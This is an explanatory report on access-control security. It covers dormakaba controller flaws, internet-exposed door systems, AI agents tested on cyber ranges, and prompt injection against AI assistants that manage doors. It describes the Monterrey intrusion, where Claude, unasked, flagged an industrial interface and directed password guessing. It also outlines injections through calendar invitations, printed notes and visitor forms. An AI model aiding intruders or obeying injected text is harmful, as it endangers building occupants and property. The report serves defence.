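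SecurityWeek's *Access System Flaws Enabled Hackers to Unlock Doors at Major European Firms* quotes dormakaba's estimate that "a few thousand customers" were potentially affected, a small number of them with high security requirements. The customers include industrial companies, energy suppliers, logistics firms and airport operators. The company knows of no attacks that exploited the flaws, which is somewhat reassuring, but an intruder who could forge the log might leave little trace.

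The most serious flaw was hard to fix. The manufacturer said it couldn't remove the service that accepts door commands because other parts of the system depend on it. It then proposed encrypting the connection, but the researchers pointed out that an intruder could also open an encrypted connection and send the same command. The eventual solution was mutual TLS, in which the server and the controller each present a digital certificate before they exchange anything. SEC Consult confirmed that this fixes the flaw.

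Only the newer K7 controllers have enough computing power for mutual TLS. The older K5 can use IPsec instead, which secures the network connection as a whole. Neither protection was on by default, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59097* (2026), the Spanish cybersecurity institute's entry for this flaw. Stockenreitner and Schober list four catalogued flaws, including this one, as present in every version of the K5, and advise owners to replace it as soon as possible. Three flaws in the server software require manual changes regardless of version, so installing the latest update isn't enough to fix them.

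Even with mutual TLS, the controller checks only that a trusted authority issued the certificate, not whom it belongs to, so one hijacked controller can command all the others it can reach. If the company uses its general certificate authority for the door system, every office computer with a certificate from it can also open doors. The researchers recommend a separate authority for the door system.

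### How an intruder reaches the network

The company says an attacker would already need access to the customer's network or hardware. That is true of nearly all these flaws, but Stockenreitner and Schober found that access was often easier to get than it should be.

The researchers' most surprising example is the biometric reader, which companies add beside the badge reader as a second factor, on the unprotected side of the door. Many of these readers connect directly to the internal network, so anyone who removes one from the wall finds a live network cable behind it. In several cases the researchers saw, the extra factor had made the door less secure. The problem isn't specific to dormakaba. An owner can avoid it by running only an encrypted reader link to the outside, or by making sure the network socket there can reach only the system it serves.

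The controller for the visitors' meeting rooms often shares a network with the controller for the server room, so an intruder who reaches the meeting-room controller can attack the other one. The remedy is to divide the network with firewalls that let each controller communicate only with the server. Some installers also ignore the rule that controllers belong inside the protected area. Stockenreitner and Schober noticed controllers under benches in the check-in hall of a large European airport.

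Intruders can also get in through ordinary office computers if these share a network with the doors, and AI agents could make flaws like these easier to find and combine.

### Why repairs take years

A phone maker can update most of its customers' phones within weeks. Door systems change much more slowly. Organisations expect to keep them for 7 to 10 years, according to Jones and colleagues, and Reitan says they often stay in place for a decade or more. If owners replaced their equipment evenly over ten years, half of the controllers of a flawed model would still be in use five years after the last one was sold.

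The parts also depend on one another. New cards need compatible readers, and encrypting the cable traffic requires a reader and a controller that both support it. Mutual TLS needs a controller with a fast enough processor, which no software update can provide. Ruth's employer may therefore put off a fairly small improvement until it can afford to replace several parts together.

Insecure products also remain on sale for a long time. HID still sells low-frequency readers of a type it introduced more than 30 years ago. Of the 16 readers Jones and colleagues compared, more supported Wiegand than OSDP. A building owner who buys such equipment this year may still be using it in the mid-2030s.

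Owners seem increasingly aware of the problem. *Mercury Security flags cybersecurity gap in access control* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a survey of 561 security professionals in which 32% said their controllers lacked cybersecurity features, up from 21% a year earlier. Controllers are unlikely to have become that much worse in a year, so the rise probably reflects higher expectations or a different group of respondents. Mercury makes controllers, so it benefits if customers decide theirs are out of date.

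An administrator can fix some weaknesses without new hardware by changing default passwords, turning off installation mode and old card types, requiring encryption where the equipment supports it, and separating the door system from the rest of the network.

### Door systems on the open internet

The easiest systems to reach are those that anyone can contact over the internet. In early 2025 the security company Modat scanned for them and found more than 49,000 devices, leaving out those in residential buildings. Modat's *What Happens When Access Management Systems Compromise Physical Security & Employee Privacy* gives figures for several countries:

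| Country | Exposed devices |
|---|---|
| Italy | 16,678 |
| Mexico | 5,940 |
| Vietnam | 5,035 |
| United States | 1,966 |
| Spain | 1,151 |
| Canada | 1,040 |
| France | 517 |
| Japan | 487 |
| Netherlands | 147 |

Italy accounts for about a third of the total. The most likely explanation is that one or two popular products, or a few large installers, use unsafe default settings.

The total covers devices that respond over the internet, whether or not a stranger could open the doors they control. Many presumably ask for a password. But some displayed staff records, photographs and biometric data to anyone who connected, and at least one also let them change employees' details and pictures. Modat warns that an intruder could create a new entry there and use it to get into the building. Others controlled vehicle gates, where an outsider could add a number plate to the list of permitted cars.

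Smaller searches have found the same problem in particular products. Stockenreitner and Schober found a few dozen dormakaba controllers online, mostly in clusters in Spain and the Netherlands, which contradicts the company's statement that an attack could come only from inside the customer's network. According to SecurityWeek, the researcher Shawn Merdinger documented nearly 40 door systems from another manufacturer that were online with default passwords. He had first shown how to hack that product in 2010.

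Newer figures cover broader categories. For *The Riskiest Connected Devices in 2026* (2026), Forescout analysed millions of devices on organisations' networks in February 2026. It ranked physical access control systems as the second-riskiest type of operational technology (computers that control physical equipment), up from fourth in 2025. The risk score combines a device's flaws and settings, its exposure to the internet and the harm an attacker could do with it, but does not count break-ins. Forescout also found that door systems often have remote management services open, including Telnet, an old service that sends everything, including passwords, unencrypted.

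Taking a door system off the public internet is cheap compared with replacing it. Modat recommends putting it behind a firewall and letting administrators connect through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection that requires a login. But the owner first has to know that the system is exposed, and telling them can be difficult. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) counts about 134,000 industrial control systems of all kinds on the open internet, roughly 70% of them on consumer or mobile networks. The registration records for addresses on those networks often name the telecoms company rather than the equipment's operator, so a researcher who finds an exposed system may not know whom to warn.

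## AI agents that attack the networks behind the doors

To exploit a flaw in a door controller, an attacker must be able to reach the controller and know how to use the flaw. SEC Consult's researchers had to rebuild a whole door system on a test bench to find its flaws, and few burglars have the training or patience to do that. An AI agent, which is an AI model that plans and acts through software tools with little human direction, could do much of the work for them.

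### What an agent adds

In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects AI to make attackers faster, more efficient and able to work on a larger scale, but not to change their goals.

For doors, an agent's skill with unfamiliar equipment may matter more than its speed. Operational technology has long had some protection from its obscurity. *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) explains that the expertise and effort needed to attack it often discourage hackers, and quotes security experts who think AI is removing that barrier. Some of these experts work for companies that sell protection, but tests also support their view. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, by the journalist Jones (2026), describes one in which Anthropic's Claude helped develop attacks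 on the small computers that water utilities use to run their equipment.

### The UK's test ranges

The most careful public measurements come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which an agent must complete a chain of steps. The agent starts with access to the network, so the tests don't measure how it would get in.

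*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two cyber ranges. The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a company network, and Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. With the same computing budget, the average number of steps completed on the company network rose from 1.7 for the oldest model to 9.8 for the newest. On the industrial system, the newest models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run got past the third step.

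In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimates that the same task would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model did not finish the Cooling Tower range, but AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer sections, so the failure reveals little about its skill with industrial equipment.

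A month later, a newer version of the same model finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. No model had completed Cooling Tower, the industrial range, before.

Going from about one step to all seven in a few months looks like a huge leap, but in a long chain a moderate improvement at each step has a large effect on the whole. Suppose every step is equally hard and one failure ends the attempt:

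| Chance of completing each step | Average steps completed | Chance of completing all seven |
|---|---|---|
| 57% | 1.3 | 2% |
| 84% | 3.7 | 30% |
| 95% | 5.7 | 70% |

The first row gives roughly the February average and the second gives the May success rate. Real steps differ in difficulty, so this is only an illustration. It suggests that a poor result on a long chain offers little reassurance, because the next version of the model may need to be only slightly more reliable to finish the chain. Ten attempts are also very few, so three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

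AI agents also perform better with more computing power. Letting them use 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of 10 million improved results by up to 59%. An attacker can pay for this increase without having any technical skill.

AISI's newest result comes from Zero Energy, a harder company network with stronger security controls and no planted route for the agent to find. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

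A model that succeeded less than 78% of the time would have under a 5% chance of twelve successes in a row, so luck is a poor explanation. The test conditions are a better reason for caution. Thesis9 points out that no security team was watching the network and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. AISI had also turned off the safeguards meant to stop the public version from helping with attacks.

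Those safeguards protect a building only if intruders have to use a model that has them. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and try to remove its restrictions. In 2025, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models at cyberattacks. AISI has since found a smaller gap, but cautions that this doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the jumps in ability that began with Mythos Preview.

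An attacker can afford to try repeatedly. If an agent succeeds in 30% of attempts, as on Cooling Tower, it has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, which would cost $250 at $50 each. The 83% figure holds only if the attempts are independent and nobody notices the failed ones, so a network that raises an alarm at the first failure is much better protected than the ranges were.

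### Booz Allen's industrial laboratory

In October 2026 the American contractor Booz Allen reported a test on real equipment in its isolated industrial laboratory. AI models met every objective in eight scenarios, according to *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026). They found their way around unfamiliar systems, changed their approach when blocked, and moved physical machinery. The machinery included a robot arm, according to the Japanese news article *AIエージェント、工場の制御システムへ約16分で到達* (三村, 2026).

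Townsend describes the headline figure of just over 16 minutes as the time from a compromise at the network's perimeter to reaching the control network. *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes* (Daws, 2026) also includes the manipulation of equipment in that time. The difference matters for a door because an intruder who reaches the controller's network must still release the lock. Both accounts start timing after the perimeter has been breached, so an intruder who began outside would need longer.

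The test is the closest public evidence on whether an agent can move from a computer network to a physical device. The models completed every scenario, so the test can't show where their limits are. Their perfect score also can't be compared with the 3 in 10 on Cooling Tower, because the networks were different. Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the subject because, according to ExecutiveBiz, it sells a product that lures attacking AI agents towards decoys.

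Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* also ranks AI models by their skill at attacking ordinary computer networks. Claude Opus 5 took full administrative control of the test network in every attempt. The highest score for a Chinese model at carrying out attacks rose from 47 to 70 in one update, compared with 86 for the top American model. These scores support AISI's finding that the skill is spreading beyond a few leading models.

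### The water utility in Monterrey

In January 2026, intruders used AI to help attack the water and drainage utility of Monterrey, Mexico. The security firm Dragos investigated, and SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* summarises its findings. The intruders used Claude to plan the intrusion and write software, and OpenAI's GPT models to process what they stole. Claude wrote about 17,000 lines of attack code. Little of it was new, but Dragos estimates that the work took hours instead of days or weeks.

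While exploring the utility's internal network, Claude found a management interface for industrial equipment, though nobody had asked it to look for one. It classified the interface as a valuable target, recommended attacking it, and directed two rounds of password guessing. All the attempts failed, and the intruders moved on to steal data elsewhere. Dragos found no evidence that they reached any control system.

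This attempt failed, but it is still worrying for anyone with an electronic door. A thief who breaks into a company's network to steal customer records may not know that the network includes a door server, or what that server does. An AI agent could recognise the server and point it out. In Monterrey, apparently only a password that the intruders couldn't guess kept them out of the interface. Door systems that still have their factory passwords lack that protection.

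Dragos also cautioned that real attackers could not use AI to attack industrial systems by itself. People directed the Monterrey attack throughout, although Claude made some of the suggestions.

### The warnings of November 2026

By late November, three European governments were reporting attacks in which agents did more of the work. Switzerland confirmed its first five such attacks, four of which succeeded, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Three of the five targets operated critical infrastructure, which includes electricity, drinking water and telecommunications, and the attackers breached two of those three operators. The Swiss authorities reported no major disruption and did not name the victims.

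The four-out-of-five figure can't be treated as a success rate, because the victims came forward voluntarily and an organisation is more likely to notice and report a break-in than a failed attempt. The term "critical infrastructure operator" describes the victim, not the computers that the agent reached, so an attack on a power company's email would count. The Swiss statements contain no indication that any agent took control of physical equipment.

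Italy's national incident response team described agents that broke into a large number of systems within a few hours and adapted within seconds when something went wrong. In Britain, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Some had taken internet services offline, and others had given the attackers access they could use later.

The British agency wrote that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. They included default passwords and services that require no login. Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also exploited old weaknesses last summer, when they reached real systems during security tests. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that most got in by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

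It is not yet clear how much total crime has grown. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) notes that at the beginning of November, experts had seen a surge in newly discovered flaws but no matching rise in their exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a "marked rise". Both can be true if attackers are using agents for break-ins they would once have carried out by hand. Forecasts are also going out of date quickly. The headline of NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) predicts AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years, but the Swiss cases became public in the same month.

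### From industrial controls to doors

No published test or confirmed incident appears to have involved an AI agent breaking into an access control system and opening a door. Concern about it is based on how closely door systems resemble the systems that agents have attacked.

Door systems closely resemble factory systems in several ways. Both have a management server on an ordinary network and specialised controllers behind it. Door controllers stay in use for years, and some, like dormakaba's, have accepted commands from any computer that could reach them. The old weaknesses listed by the NCSC closely resemble those of the door systems that Modat found on the open internet.

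The differences work in both directions:

| | Industrial plant | Door system |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | Office network, or equipment exposed to the internet | The same, or a network cable behind a reader |
| Last step | Change the right setting by the right amount | Send one release command, or add one cardholder |
| What the intruder gains | Damage or a stoppage, from any distance | Entry, if somebody is there to walk in |
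| Many sites at once | Possible | Possible for shutting systems down, but entry needs a person at each door |

The last step of an attack, causing a physical effect, is easier at a door than in a chemical plant. Somebody who wants to damage a chemical process has to understand it, and separate safety equipment may still prevent the damage. A door controller is built to release locks on command, so an agent that can send it commands has to work out almost nothing else.

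Entering a building, however, requires a person on site. An agent could break into a thousand companies' networks in one night, but no gang could send people to all of their buildings. The speed and scale that worry the NCSC therefore help a burglar less than they help a data thief. An agent could still prepare for a later entry by adding a cardholder whose badge will work next month. It could also disable the doors of many buildings at once without anyone on site.

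An agent may have less information about door products than about industrial ones. In Monterrey, Claude looked up the manufacturer's documentation, but outsiders have published much less about large door systems. This would slow an agent down. However, Booz Allen's models coped with unfamiliar equipment, and an agent inside the building's network can examine the real system.

Most intruders also have easier options. Someone who wants Ruth's laptop can copy an old badge or follow a colleague through the door, and neither requires access to the company's network. An agent makes the most sense against a well-guarded site valuable enough to justify both a network intrusion and a visit.

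A current agent with a foothold on the right network could probably open doors on a badly configured system, because current agents complete longer chains of steps on company networks and the final command is simple. There is no good evidence either way for a well-configured system, which has a separate network and controllers that check who sent each command. A direct test would be fairly cheap, since it needs only a server, a controller and a lock on a range like AISI's.

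### Defences against a fast intruder

Because the agents exploit old weaknesses, existing fixes still work. AISI recommends regular security updates, strict access controls, secure settings and thorough logs. For doors, the most useful measures are probably mutual authentication between a controller and its server, and a firewall that lets the controller communicate only with that server, because they stop an agent without anyone having to react.

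Measures that rely on a person are weaker than they used to be. Suppose Ruth's employer checks its security alerts once an hour. If an agent needs 16 minutes to get from the edge of the network to the controls, a check has only a 27% chance (16/60) of falling within that time. Even then, somebody has to understand the alert and act on it before the agent finishes.

The Italian response team warns that each action an agent takes can look like normal traffic. Defenders therefore have to look for patterns in where requests come from, how often and in what order they arrive, and how much data moves. Door systems are well suited to this because their normal traffic is so regular. A controller that receives a release command from a computer in the accounts department is almost certainly under attack, and so is a server that adds a cardholder with no matching personnel record at three in the morning.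 Such alarms should be rare enough for guards to take each one seriously, unlike the daily false alarms from a fake-finger detector.

The employer should send these alerts, and a copy of the door log, to a separate computer that the door server can't change. Otherwise an intruder who controls the server can delete the evidence. A sensor or camera that records door openings independently provides another check, because an opening with no matching log entry shows that something is wrong.

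Defenders could also use decoys, such as a fake controller that no legitimate computer contacts, which would raise an alarm as soon as an agent explored it. Booz Allen's product applies the same idea to whole networks, steering agents away from valuable systems and down false trails. Decoys depend less on recognising a particular attack, although an agent that identifies a likely decoy may avoid it.

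Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, says defenders can use AI agents too, but not as freely as attackers can. For example, an attacker loses little if an agent crashes a door controller by mistake, but a defender's agent that makes the same mistake could lock hundreds of employees out of their building.

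## AI systems that run the doors

If a building's owner puts an AI agent in charge of the doors, an intruder may be able to open them by influencing what that agent reads, rather than by breaking into the network like the agents in the previous section.

In practice, an AI-managed facility in 2026 has an ordinary access control system with an AI model connected to its cameras or management software. When Ruth holds up her badge at 7.40, the controller still checks her number against its stored rules, without using the model. The model handles alarms, reports, visitor passes and sometimes access permissions.

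### Watching, advising and commanding

The most limited kind of model scores camera images. *What's New in Ambient Access Intelligence* (Barra, 2026) describes a product that compares each door alarm with live video and clears the alarm if, for example, somebody was just leaving. At the software company ServiceNow, it processed more than 240,000 alarms and cleared 94% of them without human involvement. Barra works for the vendor and doesn't report how often the product cleared real intrusions by mistake. If one in 10,000 of the cleared alarms had been real, the guards would have missed about 23 intrusions.

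Other models advise people. SecurityInfoWatch's *Brivo Introduces MCP Server for Security System Integrators* (2026) describes a connector that lets AI assistants analyse customer accounts and monitor equipment for companies that install door systems. Bad advice has no effect until somebody acts on it, but people who trust an assistant may stop checking its advice.

Several products go further and let a model give commands:

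- Acre Via can create cardholders and change access levels once a person confirms, according to SiliconANGLE's *Acre Security launches Acre Via AI assistant for physical access control systems* (2026). It opened as a research preview in March.
- Brivo (2025) announced a phone assistant that can lock down a whole site, unlock doors and manage users by voice or text.
- PyPI's *UniFi Access MCP Server* documents an open-source connector with 34 tools, which let a model unlock doors, issue credentials, edit access policies and create visitor passes.
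- Alocity's *Access Control* advertises agents that watch entrances around the clock and "automatically execute approved actions".

These are mostly vendors' descriptions, so they show what is on offer rather than how many buildings use it. Acre Security's *Introducing Acre Intelligence* describes a gradual path in which the AI first answers questions, then makes recommendations, then runs workflows under supervision, and finally acts with limited autonomy.

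| What the model does | What it can change | What a mistake can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Scores camera images | Which alarms reach a guard | Nobody responds to a real intrusion |
| Advises a guard | Nothing directly | The guard acts on bad advice |
| Releases a lock | One door, briefly | A stranger gets in once |
| Changes permissions | Who may enter, until somebody corrects it | A stranger can come back for months |

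Changing permissions is the most dangerous power because the controller will then admit a stranger as it would any authorized person, and the log will show a valid badge.

### An agent with someone else's instructions

A language model receives its user's request and any documents it looks up as one body of text. It has no fully reliable way to distinguish an instruction from its user from a sentence in a stranger's email. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places text in material the system reads, and the system follows it as an instruction. The attacker doesn't need authority over the door, because the system already has it. Security engineers call a program tricked in this way a "confused deputy".

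All current models seem vulnerable to some extent. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public contest in which 464 people made about 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. The contestants could see the agent's whole conversation, which an intruder normally couldn't. But an intruder who can send messages freely can keep trying. At 0.5% per attempt, 100 independent attempts would have a 39% chance of at least one success.

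An injection's success rate also depends on how the text arrives. In *LivePI* (2026), injections sent by email succeeded 2% to 20% of the time, depending on the model. Those sent through channels that the system implicitly treats as a source of instructions succeeded more often. A building's agent might read visitor forms, calendars, delivery notes and intercom transcripts, so its owner should test each channel separately.

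Injected text can alter a detail of a legitimate task. At a door, that could mean a different room or a later expiry date on a genuine pass. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tested this kind of attack on five models and found success rates between 11% and 23%. Spotlighting, a defence that works through the model's prompt, lowered the rate for the most resistant model from 11.1% to 8.1% and made no useful difference to some of the others.

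### The calendar invitations

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes the best-known demonstration with physical effects. The researchers sent their own accounts calendar invitations with instructions hidden in the title, then asked Google's Gemini assistant about upcoming events. When they later thanked the assistant, it opened the windows of an apartment, switched on the boiler or turned on the lights.

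Google had tried to prevent this by giving Gemini a separate agent for each service, so that the calendar agent could not start the one that controls the home. The separation failed because the calendar agent passed its output, including the untrusted text in the title, as ordinary data to a central model that could start any agent.

Nassi and colleagues recorded these attacks on video but did not measure how often they work. Nor did they unlock a door, although the home agent can control locks too. They rated the risk of each attack by combining its impact with its likelihood:

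| Effect | Risk without defences | Risk with the defences they propose |
|---|---|---|
| Opening windows | Critical | Medium |
| Switching on the boiler | High | Low |
| Switching lights on or off | High | Low |

Open windows could let in a burglar, which they scored as "severe". They scored the privacy risk higher, as "critical", because somebody could photograph the resident. They analysed 14 threats in all, including theft of emails and secret video streaming, and reported that 73% rated high to critical, although their own list shows ten of 14, or 71%.

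The lower ratings in the last column are less certain than they look. Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, for factors such as the expertise and equipment an attacker needs. Without defences the average is 2.5, which counts as "very likely". With defences it is 1.17, which counts as "unlikely", but "moderately likely" starts at 1.2. One more point on any of the six scores would return the rating for the windows to "high". Nassi and colleagues also chose these scores by judgement, without attacking a protected system.

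They reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google then required the user's confirmation for more sensitive actions, including device control, and improved its detection of suspicious links and injected instructions. It says it reran the original attacks and many variations to check the fixes. Google called the scenarios "theoretical" in its statement, although video shows the windows opening. For a door, the confirmation is probably the most valuable fix, because it still applies when the detector misses an injection.

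### Text in front of a camera

A model that interprets camera images can read text in them, so an attacker can deliver a prompt injection on a sheet of paper. In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues placed printed notes on a table where a robot arm was supposed to sort fruit and vegetables. They gave photographs of the scene to three models and asked each for a plan.

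| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the note | 35.1% | 52.1% | 24.2% |
| Obeyed it, when mentioned | 76.7% | 56.4% | 20.7% |
| Attack success | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Success when told to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Success when a second query checks the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Success when software masks all text | 0% | 0% | 0% |

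The third row is the product of the first two, so a model can resist by overlooking the note or by reading it and refusing. Only refusal is much use as a defence, since an attacker can make the note easier to notice. Notes that imitated an order from an operator or a safety system succeeded 57% to 80% of the time on GPT-4o and Gemini, while notes that looked like ordinary labels never succeeded. All three models are well behind the current best, so the exact rates may not apply to a product bought today.

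Other experiments found higher rates. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* reports success rates of up to 95.5% against drones tracking an object, 81.8% against driving systems and 68.1% against drones choosing where to land. The drone tests used simulators, but printed signs also misled a small robot car in a real corridor. The researchers used AI to optimise the wording, which probably explains part of the difference. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports rates above 80% in real-world tests, but they fell as the text moved from one metre to five metres away. *Devil in the Lens* (2026), which tested 12 models for wearable devices, found that distance had the strongest effect.

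Distance gives a door little protection, because a visitor can hold a sheet of paper right in front of the intercom. None of these experiments involved a door camera, but the weakness is in the type of model, so any product that uses such a model should be assumed vulnerable until somebody tests it. Masking text is a good defence for a model that only judges whether someone forced a door, since it rarely needs to read, but it would not suit a model that checks delivery labels.

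Robots that use doors raise a related problem. If a sign could redirect one, whoever wrote the sign could use the robot's access permissions. The lock maker dormakaba and two partners have tested access management for autonomous robots at an Irish power plant, according to *Autonomous robots access management in industry*.

### Mistakes without an attacker

An agent can also get a harmless request wrong. Alocity's examples of plain-language commands include suspending the credentials of someone identified only as John. Ruth's workplace has 400 employees and probably several Johns. An agent that doesn't ask which John is meant might lock out the wrong man and leave a dismissed employee's badge working.

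Emergencies are harder because the agent has to infer what is happening. For *PromptShield Home*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) filmed 17 short scenes in a home. The system should have acted in three of them, which showed two genuine commands and one real fall. It should have ignored the other 14, in which, for instance, the voice came from a television or the "fall" was a yoga pose. The researchers judged that simple detectors, which respond to a keyword or a body position, would have acted in all 17. Of the nine configurations of AI models, eight carried out none of the three necessary actions and the ninth carried out one. All nine missed the fall.

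A system that never acted would have scored 82%, as high as the best AI configuration, so overall accuracy hides the failure, as it did in LivDet2025. A buyer should therefore ask what share of real emergencies the system catches and what share of ordinary events it mistakes for emergencies. Seventeen scenes are too few to estimate either rate well. Zhang and colleagues suggest using a sensitive physical sensor to detect a possible fall and a model to filter out false alarms.

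*Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) also found that AI agents struggled with unusual situations. An agent's score fell when it left out a necessary command or added a wrong one. The three best models scored 86% to 90% on requests involving several devices, but no model averaged above 49% on 25 failures, such as power cuts, lost connections and threats to life. The researchers chose the models partly for their low cost, so stronger ones might do better. But a building is most likely to need good decisions during such failures, which is one reason people must be able to release doors by hand.

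A wrong permission is the hardest mistake to notice. Suppose Ruth's manager asks the agent to let an auditor into the laboratory "for the audit", and the agent creates a permission with no end date. The auditor gets in, and nobody notices that the badge still works a year later. A test that checks only whether the auditor could enter would count this as a success. *SMH-Bench* (2026), a test for smart-home agents, also checks whether the agent left unrelated devices alone and whether it asked when a request was unclear. A door agent needs the same kind of test, one that compares the complete list of permissions before and after each request.

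Cleared alarms can be misleading too. Barra reports that unsecured doors in corporate buildings stay open for an average of 14.5 hours a week, partly because clearing an alarm doesn't close the door. An agent that treats "alarm cleared" as "door closed" will base its next decision on a false assumption.

### Narrow permissions

The simplest defence is to give the agent fewer powers. *IterInject* (2026) compares three defences on a standard set of attacks against one model, DeepSeek:

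| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 32.9% |
| Repeating the user's request to the model | 12.7% |
| A detector for injected text | 3.3% |
| Limiting the agent's tools | 0.4% |

An agent that answers questions about the door log doesn't need a tool that unlocks doors, and without one, a prompt injection can't make it unlock them. The UniFi connector follows this principle by starting in read-only mode. It also hides PINs and card secrets from the model by default, so the model cannot reveal them.

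But some agents need dangerous tools for their ordinary work. An agent that issues visitor passes needs a tool for doing so, and an attacker can misuse that tool through prompt injection. Filtering the text before the agent reads it helps, but some attacks still get through. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), whose test attacks include a request for permanent access through a smart lock, found that a filter cut successful attacks to near zero. The few that still succeeded looked like a reasonable part of the user's task.

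The agent should also have its own account. According to PyPI, most of the UniFi connector's tools for making changes log in with a local administrator's username and password. The connector then has to enforce any limits, since the account itself may be able to do much more. If the agent had a separate account with few rights, the door system would enforce the limits, and an administrator could cancel the account at once. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez gave their agent a temporary access token for the same reason.

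### Fixed rules outside the model

A stronger design lets the model propose an action while ordinary software decides whether to carry it out. *Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems* (Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for defending networks of small devices. The models choose from a closed list of ten measures. A fixed program then rejects any choice that is off the list, conflicts with another measure or exceeds the available resources, and records each step. In runs of 500 and 1,000 decisions, the system never activated conflicting measures.

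Because the design guarantees that perfect record, the record confirms that the program works but not that the models chose well. An attacker who misleads the models can still influence which permitted measure they propose. Jamshidi and colleagues also exclude attacks on the hardware, the list or the fixed program.

A short set of rules for doors could forbid the agent from giving itself or another account more rights, extending a visitor's pass past the end of the day, unlocking more than one door at a time, or disabling an exit. Somebody has to write these rules correctly and keep them up to date, and the agent must have no tool that can edit them.

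### Confirmation and logs

Acre, Brivo and the UniFi connector all ask a person to confirm changes, which works only if that person pays attention. One type of model in Zhang and colleagues' test asked the user what to do in at least 14 of the 17 scenes. A guard who gets that many questions will soon approve them without reading, so the system should carry out harmless actions without asking and ask only about important ones.

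The confirmation screen also has to be accurate. If the agent writes the summary shown there, the same injection that changed the command can make the summary look harmless. Conventional software should instead display the command itself, with the person's name, every door and the expiry date.

Requiring users to confirm a command can slow the response to an emergency. Brivo announced that its assistant executes voice commands immediately, but also that users confirm actions first. A sensible compromise depends on which mistake is easier to undo. A false lockdown is disruptive, but staff can end it within minutes, whereas relocking a door doesn't remove a stranger who has already walked in.

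Logs help with whatever gets past the other defences. Each entry should include the original request, the outside text the agent read, the command, the result of the rule check and the name of the approver. They should be stored on the same separate computer as the copy of the door log, where the agent can't edit them. A daily comparison of current permissions with approved requests would catch the auditor's forgotten badge, but it would be too late to stop a thief who needed only an hour.

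### A visitor asks for the server room

Suppose a man fills in the online visitor form at Ruth's workplace. He gives his name as Daniel, says he services cooling equipment, and names Ruth as his host on Thursday from nine to five. In the comments box, he writes text meant to persuade the agent to include the server room on his pass.

In a weak design, the agent reads the whole form and can issue a pass for any door. It adds the server room to Daniel's pass and tells Ruth that his visit is ready to approve. She is expecting an engineer, so she taps "yes". In *Beyond Instruction Override*, the lowest success rate for tampering of this kind against a model without added defences was 11%. If the tampering works at that rate and hosts overlook the extra door one time in five, about one attempt in 45 succeeds.

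A better design handles the same form as follows:

1. Ordinary software copies the name, host, date and hours into fixed fields. The agent may read the comments to draft a reply, but they cannot fill in the list of doors.
2. The agent proposes a pass. Assume the worst, that the comments have misled it and it asks for the server room anyway.
3. The fixed rules allow visitor passes to open only the main entrance and the meeting rooms. The software rejects the server room and logs the attempt.
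4. If the visit really requires the server room, Ruth makes a separate request to the person responsible for it. That person calls the cooling company on a number already on file.
5. If the company confirms the job, an employee opens the server room with their own badge and stays with Daniel. His pass never opens that door, and it expires at five.

The injection can now get Daniel at most a pass to the meeting rooms, and only if Ruth approves it. Fooling the model can't get him into the server room, as long as the rule is correct and the agent can't change it. Daniel could still deceive the employee who checks his story, but he could have tried that before the building had an agent.

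## Emergency release, keys and staff overrides

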